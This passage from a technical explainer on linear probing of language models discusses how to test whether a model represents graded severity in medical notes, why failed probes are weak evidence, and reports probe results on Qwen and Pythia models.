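| Misrepresentation | If a calmly worded note about a heart attack scores low and the model recommends rest, raising the score corrects the advice |

A linear probe gives each note a single score, so it can never rank notes in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. The same is true of a random direction, so this kind of coherence is not evidence that the model represents the concept. Consistency across different wordings is a better test.

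The test of whether the model uses the direction should also check whether its output varies by degree. If the model's advice jumps from "rest at home" to "call an ambulance" at one point on the scale and is otherwise constant, the direction may only encode whether the case is an emergency. A graded concept should also affect intermediate advice, such as whether to see a doctor today or next week.

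Another option is to give the model two notes, ask which patient should be seen first, and swap the notes' severity components, which should reverse the answer. This test suits label-free probes because it requires no agreed unit of severity.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. A model might track the severity of burns and of infections along separate directions and use both. It would then represent severity in some sense, but a single linear probe would measure it poorly.

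### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because it shows only that this kind of probe could not read the concept at that layer with that training data. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions that may be wrong, including that each concept has a single linear direction, that this direction stays the same across contexts, and that it is confined to one layer. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may hold representations in several formats, in which case one probe could test only some of them.

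A lack of training data can also hide a signal. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael's probe found almost nothing with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens but a clear signal with more than about 540,000. The low scores varied very little from run to run, so a narrow margin of error did not mean the probe had enough data. The choice of training text also mattered. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia articles found the signal, but one trained on general web text scored about zero.

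A label-free probe can fail because its objective led it to a different concept, so it is useful to train a supervised probe on the same hidden states as a check. If both fail, the hidden states may still contain the concept in a form that neither probe can detect. The model may also compute a graded concept such as severity only when prompted about it, in which case a probe on a neutral prompt would find nothing.

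A negative result is more convincing if the same method works elsewhere and the researcher has ruled out the obvious explanations, as with Carmichael's result for Pythia 1.4B. The model's partial correlation was only 0.106, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for six other Pythia models. No layer did much better, and a small neural network did not raise the signal to the other models' level. The model had scored 0.314 early in training, so it had apparently lost a signal it once had. Even so, 0.106 was higher than the scores of all ten probes Carmichael trained on shuffled labels, which suggests that a little of the signal remained.
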